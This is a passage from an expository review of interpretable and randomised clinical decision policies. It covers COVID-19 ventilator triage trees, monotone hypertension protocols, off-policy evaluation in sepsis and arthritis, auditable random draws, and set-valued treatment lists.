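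The backward algorithm described in the previous section produced a very simple protocol from this model. It excludes patients who score 11 or more at the first assessment and 10 or more at either reassessment. The researchers then simulated the whole epidemic wave 100 times with a limited number of ventilators, drawing patients at random from the records. The table shows the average results with 180 ventilators. Excess deaths are those above the 543 that occurred without a shortage.

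| Rule | Deaths | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |
| New York State, 2015 | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| Learned tree, SOFA only | 574.1 | 31.1 |
| Unrestricted policy, SOFA only | 568.5 | 25.5 |

The state rule saved only two or three more lives than first come, first served, and the two rules were also very close at other levels of shortage. The learned tree had 22% fewer excess deaths than the state rule, a difference of 8.8 deaths. The unrestricted policy had 14.4 fewer than the state rule. The gap of 5.6 deaths between the tree and the unrestricted policy is an estimate of how many deaths are added by requiring an interpretable policy.

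That estimate is rough, because the algorithm may have missed a better tree and the unrestricted policy is optimal only for the one-patient model. In the simulated hospital, unrestricted policies that also used age or other illnesses did worse than the one that used SOFA alone. Dividing 807 patients into more states leaves fewer patients in each, which makes the estimated probabilities less reliable. With an accurate model, extra information should not make the best policy worse.

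The state rule did badly partly because more than 40% of the patients it excluded at the first assessment would have survived on a ventilator, compared with 32.7% of all patients. A lottery would have excluded fewer likely survivors. One probable reason is that the rule excludes patients who score 0, presumably because people without organ failure should not need a ventilator, but everyone in these records needed one. At the reassessments, the state rule also gives low priority to patients who score 8 or 9 and are not improving, while the learned tree keeps them on the ventilator.

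Adding age to the tree made the results worse. With 180 ventilators, the tree with age excluded about 234 patients on average, compared with 192 for the SOFA-only tree, and more patients died. A tree that could also use body mass index and other illnesses did about as well as SOFA alone. Ethicists disagree about using age in triage, so it is useful for a committee to know that leaving it out did not increase deaths here.

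With 25 possible scores and two directions of change at each reassessment, the unrestricted policy needs at most 125 lines, which is not especially long. Grand-Clément and colleagues still call it uninterpretable, probably because its decisions are chosen separately and need not follow any pattern that a clinician could remember or explain.

The comparison unfairly favours the learned policies over the state rule, because data from the same 807 patients were used both to learn those policies and to simulate the test. A fairer test would use patients from other hospitals. The thresholds may also be wrong for another disease, or for COVID-19 after treatment improved.

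### High blood pressure

Garcia and colleagues studied a different kind of readability. Doctors expect sicker patients to receive stronger treatment, and a monotone policy always follows that pattern. If the states are ordered from healthiest to sickest and the treatments from weakest to strongest, a policy is monotone when

$$\pi(s) \le \pi(s') \quad \text{whenever} \quad s \le s'.$$

A monotone policy requires a complete ranking of treatments, even where doctors have no clear reason to rank one drug above another. A class-ordered monotone policy ranks only groups of treatments, such as all single drugs below all pairs of drugs, and may choose freely within a group. If the groups agree with the full ranking, every monotone policy is also class-ordered, so the best class-ordered policy performs at least as well as the best monotone policy.

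The researchers used 4,590 records from a US national health survey, covering adults aged 40 to 60 with no history of heart disease or stroke, who represented 66.5 million people. Each year for ten years, the model chose one of 196 combinations of up to five medications for each record. The aim was to maximise quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in full health as 1 and a year with illness or side effects as less.

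| Policy | QALYs lost per 100,000 people, compared with the optimum | Loss per person |
|---|---|---|
| Class-ordered monotone | 15.38 | 81 minutes |
| Monotone | 15.55 | 82 minutes |
| 2017 clinical guideline | 3,262 | 12 days |

By these estimates, requiring a monotone policy accounts for less than 0.5% of the guideline's shortfall. The shortfall itself is less certain, because Garcia and colleagues evaluated all the policies in the model they used to compute the optimum. Any error in the assumed benefits of treatment could therefore favour their policies over the guideline. The comparison between the monotone policies and the optimum is more reliable, because the researchers optimised all three for the same model.

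The optimal policy looked strange for some patients. For example, in the tenth year it prescribes one drug to a 45-year-old non-smoker with moderately raised blood pressure and no diabetes if this person has stayed healthy, but none after a heart attack or stroke. In the model, preventing a first event has great value, but after one, the further benefit of the drug is smaller than the burden of taking it. Both monotone policies continue the drug in every state, which loses less than 0.0001 QALYs, or under an hour of healthy life. This difference is so small that a slight error in the assumed side effects could reverse the ranking, and a doctor would have good reason to prefer a monotone policy.

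Monotone and class-ordered policies differ when the same person has higher blood pressure. After a stroke, the optimal policy replaces a beta blocker with an ACE inhibitor, which the researchers rank as slightly weaker. A monotone policy can't make that change, but a class-ordered policy can because both treatments are single drugs. The class-ordered policy therefore performs as well as the optimal policy in this case.

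The number of QALYs lost by using a readable protocol depends on who the patients are and how the researchers rank the treatments. The next table shows the loss per 100,000 people when the researchers changed one assumption at a time. Its first row differs from the main results because the researchers left out about 13 million people for whom at least one computation took more than an hour.

| Assumption | Class-ordered monotone | Monotone |
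|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 18.31 | 18.33 |
| Treatments ranked and grouped by effect on diastolic pressure | 19.60 | 71.49 |
| Starting weight spread evenly over the states | 121.36 | 129.13 |

Diastolic pressure, the lower of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading, does not enter the model's calculation of risk, so ranking treatments by it leads the monotone policy to make poor choices. In the main analysis everybody starts healthy, which gives little weight to decisions after a heart attack or stroke. When those decisions get more weight, the loss is about seven times as large, but still only about 11 hours per person.

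For these figures, the researchers computed a separate policy for each survey record, covering six health conditions in each of ten years. Even the unrestricted policy for one person would fit on a page. The figures do not measure the loss from using a single flowchart to treat hypertension in all 66.5 million people, which could be much larger because the flowchart would have to ignore many differences between them.

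### Arthritis and sepsis: judging a policy from past records

In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) fitted decision trees to past treatment choices, so that each leaf contained patients whom clinicians tended to treat alike. Their simplest policy is deterministic and gives every patient in a leaf the most common treatment there.

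They tried this on 1,565 people with rheumatoid arthritis and 11,482 with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients with arthritis often stay on the same drug for years, so the researchers used separate trees for the first treatment, for whether to switch, and for what to switch to. These trees predicted clinicians' choices slightly better than a neural network that used the full history, scoring 0.949 against 0.918 on the measure used earlier for POETREE. For sepsis, the trees scored 0.868 and the network 0.881. The readable trees therefore described current practice with little or no loss of accuracy.

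Whether the resulting policies would help patients is harder to establish, because nobody had treated patients with them. Matsson and colleagues used importance sampling, which gives more weight to past patients whose treatment resembled the new policy. A patient's weight is

$$\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy's probability of the treatment the patient received and $\mu$ is the clinicians' estimated probability of choosing it. For a deterministic policy, a single different treatment makes the weight zero. Sepsis patients had up to six decisions, one every four hours. If clinicians agreed with the policy half the time at each decision, only one patient in 64 would match it throughout. Among about 2,300 test patients, that leaves 36.

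The effective sample size expresses this loss of information as the number of equally weighted patients who would give a similarly precise estimate. Higher values in the table are better. The arthritis value is 10 minus a disease activity score. The sepsis value counts survival as 100 and death as −100.

| Policy | Arthritis: value | Effective sample | Sepsis: value | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
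| Current practice | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| Random draw from the three most common | −0.5 | 639 | 75.1 | 629 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.0 | 5.3 | 89.3 | 1.7 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −1.8 | 7.3 | 83.0 | 19.3 |
| Completely random treatment | 1.7 | 1.3 | 97.9 | 1.6 |

Such estimates can be misleading. The sepsis value of 97.9 in the last row would mean that 99% of patients survive if doctors choose treatments at random, compared with 86% under current practice, but it depends on the equivalent of fewer than two patients. The estimates for the reinforcement-learning policies (the Q-network and Q-learning rows) are not much better supported, so their high sepsis scores are not evidence that they would do better than the tree.

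The arthritis tree has much better support, and its estimated advantage over current practice was clear across 50 random splits of the data. The deterministic sepsis tree's results varied enough that their range included the value of current practice. The other main weakness of past records would remain even with a large effective sample. If clinicians reacted to something unrecorded, such as a patient's appearance, patients who received the usual treatment may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected their recovery.

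The researchers can't calculate a price of interpretability for either disease because the value of the best unrestricted policy is unknown. Their comparison of deterministic and random policies also doesn't measure how much value is lost by ruling out randomness, because the random policy draws from common treatments in proportion to how often clinicians used them, and nobody optimised those probabilities. The comparison does show that deterministic policies can be harder to evaluate. For sepsis, allowing three treatments made the effective sample ten times as large, so a hospital could evaluate the random policy far more reliably before using it.

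### Two studies with several objectives

Wan, Zhang and Song (2020), in *Multi-Objective Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control*, looked for policies that balance new infections against lost economic output. They allowed only deterministic policies, arguing that assigning restrictions at random "may not be feasible". Their readable policies use two thresholds on the number of infectious people. A city might have no restrictions below 20, moderate ones from 20 to 99, and a strict closure from 100 upwards.

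The method was tested in a simulation of COVID-19 in six Chinese cities, with three levels of restrictions. Every week, a computer updated its estimates of how the disease was spreading and chose new thresholds. An auditor could easily check whether a city had followed that week's thresholds, but would need the model and the data to check how they had been chosen.

A neural network performed slightly better than the threshold rules in some cases, but Wan and colleagues say that the overall difference was not large. This suggests that using interpretable rules sacrifices little performance, although they show the difference only in a chart. They did not measure how much banning randomisation reduced performance. Because they searched only with weighted sums, they could also have missed threshold policies on any non-convex parts of the Pareto front.

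In *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, Bansal and Sharma (2025) compared six methods for balancing survival against length of stay in intensive care. Three took the weights on the two goals as an input, so a clinician could change the weights without retraining the model. The other three learned a single policy for equal weights. Bansal and Sharma tested 11 weightings on past hospital records. They do not say whether the policies had to be deterministic, and they set no limit on the policies' complexity.

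PEDA DT, the authors' preferred method, uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. One of their evaluation methods learns from the records what rewards tend to follow each action. In that evaluation, with a weight of 0.1 on survival, PEDA DT scored 0.643 and the best fixed policy scored 0.594. But when only survival counted, PEDA DT scored 0.529 and a fixed policy trained for equal weights scored 0.574. A policy with adjustable weights therefore did not always outperform a fixed one at the weights chosen.

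Bansal and Sharma recognise that clinicians may be reluctant to use a model they can't understand, but they did not measure the effect of requiring determinism or compare PEDA DT with a readable policy such as a small tree. Their results also combine the two goals into one score at each weighting, so a reader can't see how many extra days in intensive care each gain in survival would require.

### The missing comparison

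No published clinical study appears to compute the Pareto front both with and without randomisation. The closest research is on breast cancer care under a limited budget. *The Effect of Budgetary Restrictions on Breast Cancer Diagnostic Decisions* uses a mixed-integer program to find the best decisions after a mammogram for each of a series of budget levels. *Analysis of Mammography Screening Policies under Resource Constraints* (Cevik, Ayer and colleagues, 2018) studies how to use a limited supply of mammograms. According to Garcia and colleagues, the policies in that study had to be monotone in risk, so that if a woman qualified for screening, any woman at higher risk did too.

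In *A multi-objective constrained partially observable Markov decision process model for breast cancer* (2022), Helmeczi, Kavaklioglu and colleagues extended this work to two objectives, increasing QALYs and lowering the lifetime risk of dying from breast cancer. They computed fronts at several budgets for women aged 40 to 100. Optimising one objective alone generally improved it very little and made the other much worse, while optimising a weighted sum produced balanced results.

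Researchers have directly measured how much value is lost by ruling out randomised policies on standard test problems outside medicine. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) compares the best deterministic and randomised policies that its methods find under a budget, when the decision-maker can't observe the state directly. With a fixed number of decisions, the two had nearly the same value in all but two problems. In one of those two, a problem about sampling rocks, the loss was still within 1% for at least 80% of the starting points. Some policies for problems with no fixed end lost substantially more.

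There is a good reason to expect a small loss in a detailed screening model with one budget. As an earlier section noted, a fully observed problem with one limit needs at most one random choice. Suppose the best policy is fixed except for women aged 62 at moderate risk, who get a mammogram with probability 0.4. If they make up 1% of all women and the mammogram would give each of them 0.01 QALYs, never screening them at that age keeps the policy within budget and costs

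$$0.4 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.00004$$

QALYs per woman, or about 21 minutes. The best deterministic policy loses no more than that.

Researchers who already have such a model could check this with little extra work. To allow randomisation, they would drop the mixed-integer program's yes-or-no variables and any rules about the policy's shape. Running both versions at each budget would give the two fronts.

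The loss could be much larger in a protocol short enough to read, as with the small trees in the previous section. If the random choice applied to a leaf containing half of all women and the other numbers stayed the same, replacing that choice with "no mammogram" would lose 0.002 QALYs per woman, or about 18 hours.

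## Randomising, or leaving a choice open, in a protocol that can still be checked

A hospital can randomise treatment and still have a protocol that staff can read and an auditor can check. It can randomly pick one of a few fixed protocols for each patient, or randomise a single line of an otherwise fixed protocol. Instead of randomising, it can also list several acceptable treatments and let the clinician and patient choose.

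### One draw per patient, or one at every visit

If a clinic picks a deterministic protocol at random at the start of treatment and keeps to it, the patient's chart contains the complete protocol, and a pharmacist can predict every later order from it. If the clinic instead makes a new random choice at every visit, nobody can know in advance which drug the patient will get.

That predictability makes patients' results less equal. In White's example, a fair coin gives an average of (15, 15) whether the clinic flips it once per patient or at every visit. With one flip, a patient's total on the first objective is either 30 or 0, so the standard deviation between patients is 15. With a flip at every visit, good and bad luck partly cancel out, and the standard deviation is only

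$$\frac{3}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{1-0.9^2}} \approx 3.4.$$

The clinic can compromise between the two by redrawing every $n$ visits and keeping to the chosen drug in between. The standard deviation is then $15\sqrt{(1-0.9^n)/(1+0.9^n)}$.

| When the clinic draws | Standard deviation of a patient's first total |
|---|---|
| Once per patient | 15 |
| Every 12 visits | 11.2 |
| Every 6 visits | 8.3 |
| At every visit | 3.4 |

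Game theorists usually treat the two schemes as interchangeable because, by Kuhn's theorem, a single draw among deterministic policies can reproduce anything that repeated draws can do, and vice versa. But *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), an overview of research on simple strategies, points out that this equivalence relies on unlimited memory. Main and Randour explain that imitating a coin flip at every step forever requires a single draw from uncountably many deterministic policies, infinitely many of which need infinite memory. Even 20 visits allow about a million possible lists of A and B, most with no pattern a clinician could remember. A clinic that wants readable protocols therefore has to choose between the schemes.

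Fresh random draws can partly replace memory. Suppose a protocol must keep repeating both a kidney test and a liver test, with one test per visit. A fixed rule that looks only at the current state would order the same test every time. A coin flip at each visit will keep returning to both tests with probability 1, but it has a 1 in 32 chance of skipping the kidney test throughout any given run of five visits. Noting the last choice on the chart works better, as with the two drugs in the section on trees.

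### How little chance is needed

As an earlier section explained, when rewards are discounted, a protocol can usually reach any point on an edge of the front, the line between two neighbouring corners, by randomising in a single state. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* proves that this holds for every edge when the aim is a low long-run average cost per step. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and that, under every policy, the process settles into a single group of recurring states.

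The right probability is not always obvious. Suppose two neighbouring protocols differ only in the drug they prescribe at a relapse. With the expensive drug, patients are in relapse at 10% of visits and drugs cost £90 per visit on average. With the cheap drug, the figures are 20% and £50. A hospital wants the midpoint, 15% and £70. A fair coin at each relapse would overshoot, because patients go ten visits on average between relapses after the expensive drug and only five after the cheap one, so each draw for the expensive drug lasts twice as long. The paper gives the correct probability in closed form:

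$$\alpha = \frac{b\,\nu_1}{b\,\nu_1 + (1-b)\,\nu_2}.$$

Here $b$ is the first protocol's weight in the target, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are the shares of visits at which patients are in the randomised state under the first and second protocols. With $b = 0.5$, $\nu_1 = 0.1$ and $\nu_2 = 0.2$, the hospital should prescribe the expensive drug at a relapse with probability one third.

The paper doesn't calculate what it would cost to round this state to a single action, but the cost follows from the two ends of the edge. If their value vectors are $\mathbf{V}_1$ and $\mathbf{V}_2$, always following the first protocol changes the averages by

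$$\mathbf{V}_1 - \big(b\mathbf{V}_1 + (1-b)\mathbf{V}_2\big) = (1-b)(\mathbf{V}_1 - \mathbf{V}_2).$$

In the example, rounding to the expensive drug lowers the share of visits in relapse by 5 percentage points and raises the cost by £20 per visit. If £70 is a firm limit, the hospital has to round to the cheap drug instead, which raises the share of visits in relapse from 15% to 20%. If neither figure is a firm limit, the hospital can round to the nearer end of the edge, which is at most half the edge's length away.

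A clinic that can count relapses doesn't have to round the probability. If it gives the expensive drug at every third relapse and the cheap one at the other two, the long-run averages are exactly those of the random rule. This works for any probability that is a fraction with a small denominator, and it adds only one number to the chart.

Randomising in one state can also leave a protocol easy to read. The paper's application is a sensor that decides when to transmit its measurements over an unreliable channel. Each corner of the front is a threshold rule, under which the sensor transmits once enough time has passed since its last successful update. Neighbouring corners have neighbouring thresholds. Under a screening rule of the same form, a clinic might scan everyone whose last scan was six months ago and one in three patients whose last scan was five months ago.

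With more objectives, more lines of the protocol may need a random choice. The paper puts the number at up to $K$ states for $K$ objectives, when the target lies inside a face of the front and not on an edge. The Feinberg and Shwartz bound mentioned earlier is slightly lower, at $K-1$, because an analyst can describe any point on the front as the best value of one objective subject to limits on the other $K-1$. A hospital that maximises survival within limits on cost, relapses and bed days would need at most three random lines. It could instead make one draw per patient among at most $K$ deterministic protocols.

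Clinicians often see only test results, not the disease itself. Main and Randour's limit on the size of a mixture, one more deterministic policy than there are objectives, also applies to such partially observed problems. If every policy's averages are finite, a mixture of that size can match any achievable averages exactly. Otherwise, it can come as close as desired. Main and Randour also show that randomising is unnecessary when the averages are finite and the objectives have a strict order of priority, such as survival first and comfort only to break ties.

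Their theorem doesn't guarantee that the policies in the mixture are readable, however. In a partially observed problem, each deterministic policy may need unlimited memory. Without that memory, drawing one policy per patient can do worse than flipping a coin at every visit. In the two-drug example in the section on trees, the first scored −9 and the second scored 0.

### Making a draw checkable

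An auditor needs to know that the hospital made each draw by chance, made it only once, and followed the result. Recording the result lets the auditor check only that the hospital followed it. A manager who wants a particular patient to receive drug B, which the protocol gives with probability 0.3, could quietly rerun the random number generator until B comes up, which would take about 3.3 attempts on average.

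Cryptography offers a remedy, and Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a scheme of this kind for automated decisions in 2017. For a clinic it might work as follows:

1. **Commit.** Before the first patient arrives, the hospital picks a long secret number, the seed, and publishes a fingerprint of it. Nobody can practically work out the seed from the fingerprint, and the hospital can't later produce a different seed that matches.
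2. **Mix in an outside number.** The hospital combines the seed with a number that it can't control or foresee, such as the result of a public lottery on a later date. Trying many seeds beforehand is then useless.
3. **Draw.** For each decision, a published formula turns the combined seed, the patient's record number and the visit number into a value between 0 and 1. If the protocol gives A with probability 0.7, a value below 0.7 means A.
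4. **Log.** The clinic records the patient's state, the protocol version, the value and the treatment given.
5. **Replay.** The auditor obtains the seed, checks it against the fingerprint and recomputes every value.

The seed must stay secret while the protocol is in use, because staff who know it can predict every draw. If an auditor shouldn't see it either, the hospital can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which confirms that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it.

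Replay can't detect a false entry in the patient's state. If patients with severe symptoms get A with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.5, a doctor who has seen a random value of 0.8 can obtain A for a patient with mild symptoms by recording them as severe. The clinic should therefore lock the state before it releases the value. For the same reason, researchers running trials conceal the next assignment until a patient has enrolled.

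One draw per patient is easier to audit than repeated draws. The auditor reads the two or three protocols in the mixture, checks one value for each patient, and can then treat every later decision as deterministic. A draw at each of 12 visits would give the auditor 12 values per patient to check, and 12 recorded states that somebody could have altered.

### Scarce drugs, trials and ordinary care

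Randomising a choice may be wrong for the patient even if nobody can rig the draw. The case for it is strongest when resources are scarce. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that fairness often requires a lottery when a computer ranks people for something that not all of them can have. They note that lotteries have already been used to allocate COVID-19 treatments and places at medical schools.

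Their argument rests on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, which is a reason of fairness for giving something to a particular person. In the earlier example of two patients with equal claims to the last dose of a drug, a lottery gives the loser at least a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction". He adds that if equal claims deserve equal chances, a slightly weaker claim can hardly deserve none. He therefore favours a lottery in which stronger claims get better odds.

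Suppose there is one dose and three patients, with claims of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. If fairness means odds proportional to the claims, a fair lottery gives them chances of 45%, 30% and 25% of getting the dose. If the claims are also the patients' chances of being saved by the dose, the lottery saves 0.71 lives on average, while giving the dose to the first patient saves 0.9.

Brad Hooker, another philosopher, objects that a weighted lottery could sometimes let a very weak claim beat a very strong one. Jain and colleagues illustrate the objection with two pairs of kidney patients. In one pair the chances of survival are 0.51 and 0.49, and in the other 0.99 and 0.01. The average loss from a weighted lottery happens to be the same for both pairs, just under one life per 100 kidneys:

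$$0.49 \times (0.51 - 0.49) = 0.01 \times (0.99 - 0.01) = 0.0098.$$

Most people would still accept the lottery more readily for the first pair, so they must care about more than the average. In the second pair, the rare unlucky draw denies a kidney to someone whose life the transplant would almost certainly have saved.

Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, which gives some of the supply directly to the people with the strongest claims and raffles the rest among people near the cut-off. They tested this on Swiss records of unemployed people, where the aim was to help those who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. When they chose the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, 63.3% of the choices were correct. Raffling half the places among people near the cut-off lowered this by only 0.8 percentage points.

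Another version trained 11 models on different samples of the data. People whom all 11 models ranked in the top quarter got help. A lottery decided the remaining places, weighted by how many models ranked each person in the top quarter. With one type of model, the lottery decided 32% of the places and the result was 0.2 points worse.

These losses are small because the predictions hardly distinguish people near the cut-off. In medicine, the loss would depend on how well the score predicts benefit. At the first assessment, New York's triage rule, described earlier, picked out likely survivors less well than a lottery would have.

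Jain and colleagues also worry about people whom every institution rejects. If three hospitals each treat a quarter of the same applicants and use the same ranking, all three reject the same 75%. If each hospital instead runs its own lottery with equal odds, the share rejected by all three falls to $0.75^3$, or 42%. In their simulations with more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery that gave up 2% of expected benefit cut the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20%.

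They exclude criminal justice from the use of lotteries because a court must judge each defendant separately and not in comparison with others. The same exclusion seems to apply to ordinary medical treatment. When the pharmacy has plenty of both olanzapine and ziprasidone, no patient's claim competes with another's, so nothing outweighs the doctor's duty to choose the best treatment for each patient or the aim of treating like cases alike.

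Random assignment in trials has a different justification. It keeps doctors' unrecorded reasons from influencing who gets which drug, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the drugs. The usual ethical condition is equipoise, meaning real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better, and patients must also consent. The results should end that uncertainty. A hospital that puts a draw in a standing protocol because the evidence is unclear should likewise collect the results and set a date for reviewing them, so that the draw doesn't continue after it stops being justified.

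Uncertainty by itself doesn't require a draw, though. If two drugs look equally good and neither is scarce, the hospital can offer both.

### Lists of acceptable actions

A set-valued policy lists acceptable actions for each state and leaves the choice to a person. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, call this a "non-deterministic" policy, but it involves no probabilities. Like Lizotte and colleagues, they wanted to leave room for doctors' judgement.

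The difficulty is to guarantee a good result when nobody knows which listed actions people will choose. Milani Fard and Pineau assume the worst. If $\Pi(s)$ is the list for state $s$, its value is

$$V^{\Pi}(s) = \min_{a \in \Pi(s)} \Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^{\Pi}(s')\Big],$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward, and they require $V^{\Pi}(s) \ge (1-\varepsilon)V^*(s)$ in every state. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, even a user who always picks the worst listed action gets at least 95% of the best possible value. To calculate the worst case, they reverse the sign of every reward and solve an ordinary MDP restricted to the listed actions.

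Listing every action that is within 5% of the best one breaks the guarantee. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* that such a test assumes every later choice is optimal. Suppose every decision about a patient with sepsis offers an alternative that multiplies the chance of survival by 0.95. Each alternative passes the test, but a patient whose doctor takes the alternative at all 18 decisions over three days has only $0.95^{18}$, or about 40%, of the best chance of survival.

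Tang and colleagues instead count an action as acceptable only if it stays within the margin even when people later make the worst choices listed. When patients can't return to an earlier state and no reward is negative, an analyst can build these lists by working backwards from the last decision. In the sepsis example, this method lists the alternative only at the last decision, because taking it once uses up the 5% margin. Working backwards tends to leave more choice at later decisions than at earlier ones. Milani Fard and Pineau search for the lists with the most actions in total, which takes much longer and is practical only for a few hundred combinations of state and action.

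Their medical example uses a trial of over 4,000 people with depression, who could go through up to four treatment steps. The model has 19 treatments and four bands of symptom severity, and the aim is remission. The table shows the lists for the second step.

| Symptom score | Best treatment | Added within 1% | Added within 1.5% | Added within 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 | Cognitive therapy | none | Sertraline | Bupropion; citalopram with buspirone |
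| 9 to 12 | Citalopram with bupropion | none | Citalopram with cognitive therapy | none |
| 12 to 16 | Venlafaxine | none | Citalopram with buspirone | Cognitive therapy |
| 16 to 27 | Cognitive therapy | Citalopram with cognitive therapy | none | none |

A doctor could easily use this table, and Milani Fard and Pineau suggest that doctors who rely more on their own judgement read further to the right. But the lists treat the estimated remission rates as exact. Because the data are split among so many treatments and bands, differences of 1% or 2% may well be noise, and a treatment missing from a list may be as good as those on it.

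They tested the idea on people playing a web game, not on clinicians. Players had ten clicks to find as many Wikipedia pages containing a target word as they could, and some saw highlighted words from a set-valued policy with a 10% margin. For three of the four target words with enough data, players with hints did clearly better than both players without hints and the computer alone. With the word "marriage", they found 2.63 pages on average, against 1.94 for players without hints and 1.88 for the computer. For "animal", where the computer played badly, the hints made no clear difference. No group saw only the single best suggestion, so the experiment can't show that a list helps people more than one recommendation does.

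Tang and colleagues applied their method to the records of 20,940 sepsis patients, with 750 patient states and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. With a 5% margin, half the states had more than one acceptable treatment. Most of the alternatives were similar doses, but the method also often treated very high doses of both as equivalent to giving neither. Tang and colleagues suggest that some patients are so ill that neither makes much difference. Another possible explanation is that doctors give the highest doses to the sickest patients, so a model that describes severity imperfectly could underestimate the benefit. A hospital should find out which explanation is right before listing very high doses and no treatment as alternatives for the same patient.

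The 5% margin also allows more extra deaths among patients with a better outlook. Survival again scores 100 and death −100, so, ignoring discounting, a value of 90 corresponds to 95% survival. A 5% margin allows a value of 85.5, or 92.75% survival, which raises the death rate from 5% to 7.25%. For a patient with a value of 20, or 60% survival, the same margin raises it only from 40% to 40.5%. Tang and colleagues found longer lists for healthier patients and thought that treatment might matter less for them, but the wider margin at high values may be part of the reason. A committee would do better to set the margin in extra deaths per 1,000 patients.

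With several objectives, the lists can come from dominance instead of a margin. Lizotte and Laber first considered a rule that ignores differences too small to matter, with a threshold of 0.5 in this example. One drug then eliminates another if it is no more than 0.5 worse on any objective and more than 0.5 better on at least one. If three drugs score (4.9, 4.9), (3, 5.2) and (1.8, 5.6), the first eliminates the second and the second eliminates the third, but the first does not eliminate the third. A doctor comparing only the first and third drugs would keep both, but adding the second would remove the third. To avoid this, Lizotte and Laber eliminate a drug only if another is at least as good on every objective and better by more than the threshold on at least one. They attach a warning to drugs that gain a little on one objective and lose a lot on another.

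In the CATIE data, this rule left 4.30 of the five starting drugs on average, even after removing those with warnings, and ordinary Pareto dominance left 4.14, so neither narrowed the choice much. A stricter version keeps a drug only if no other option beats it, whichever listed drugs the doctor and patient choose later. It left 2.56 drugs on average, which is more useful in the clinic, and it is safer if preferences change during treatment.

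### What happens when people make the choice

Letting patients choose can do better than randomising when they know what they want. Suppose the strong drug scores (9, 1) and the mild drug scores (1, 9), and half the patients put a weight of 0.75 on symptom relief while the other half put a weight of 0.25 on it. If patients choose for themselves, each gets a weighted score of 7. If the clinic flips a coin, each gets 7 or 3 with equal probability, an average of 5. The average scores across all patients are (5, 5) either way.

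That balance depends on what the patients prefer. If 90% of them prefer the strong drug, the averages become (8.2, 1.8), and a hospital with a limit on total side effects may exceed it. The worst-case guarantee covers only the reward in the model, not a shared budget or any objective that the analyst left out. A set-valued policy can produce a range of results, and the hospital learns which one it gets only after the patients have chosen.

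Testing such a policy on past records raises the same problem. To evaluate theirs, Tang and colleagues spread 99% of the probability over the listed treatments and 1% over the others. They estimated its value at 84.3 by one method and 89.7 by another. The best single-action policy scored 91.6 and 92.2, and what doctors had done scored 73.1. But those estimates assume a random choice from each list. Doctors might choose better or worse than that, and might all choose alike.

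Doctors' choices may also be unfair. Jain and colleagues reject human inconsistency as a substitute for a deliberate lottery, because social biases can concentrate the bad outcomes on marginalised groups. The same could happen with a list if doctors steered some groups towards the cheaper treatment. An auditor can easily check that each treatment was on the list, but that check wouldn't reveal the steering. The hospital would also have to record who made each choice and why, and compare the choices made for similar patients in different groups.

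### Menus of complete protocols

A hospital can also let people choose once from a menu of complete protocols that balance the objectives differently. Every decision after that is deterministic. The analyst can state each protocol's averages in advance, which isn't possible for a set-valued policy.

There are also far fewer treatment plans to check. In one part of the CATIE analysis, Lizotte and Laber found more than $10^{124}$ ways of choosing one listed drug for each patient in the data, but only 1,213 of these corresponded to a rule of the simple form used in the analysis. A menu might have only a few dozen entries, but an auditor still has to read all of them.

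*Navigating Trade-offs* (Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues, 2024) proposes grouping a large set of policies by both their average results and their behaviour, so that a decision-maker can look at broad types of policy before individual ones. In four test environments, this method outperformed k-medoids, a standard method that picks a few typical policies and assigns each of the others to the nearest one.

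Including behaviour is sensible because policies with almost identical averages can treat patients very differently. An earlier section described two schedules from White's example. One gives A for six visits and then almost only B, and the other repeats A, B, B, A, B, A, A, B. Their averages differ by less than 0.03 on each objective, so a summary based on averages alone would group them together.

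Grouping helps people navigate a menu of protocols, but it can't replace an audit. A committee that approves one typical protocol from a group hasn't checked the others, any of which could contain a dangerous step. It is safer to use the groups to shorten the menu and offer only protocols that somebody has read in full.

A short menu of deterministic schedules may lose little. In White's example with a discount factor of 0.9, seven evenly spaced schedules would be enough to come within 2.5 points, on both objectives, of any trade-off on the line from (30, 0) to (0, 30). If the hospital later needs a balance between two neighbouring schedules, it can draw one at random for each patient, and the auditor will already have read both.
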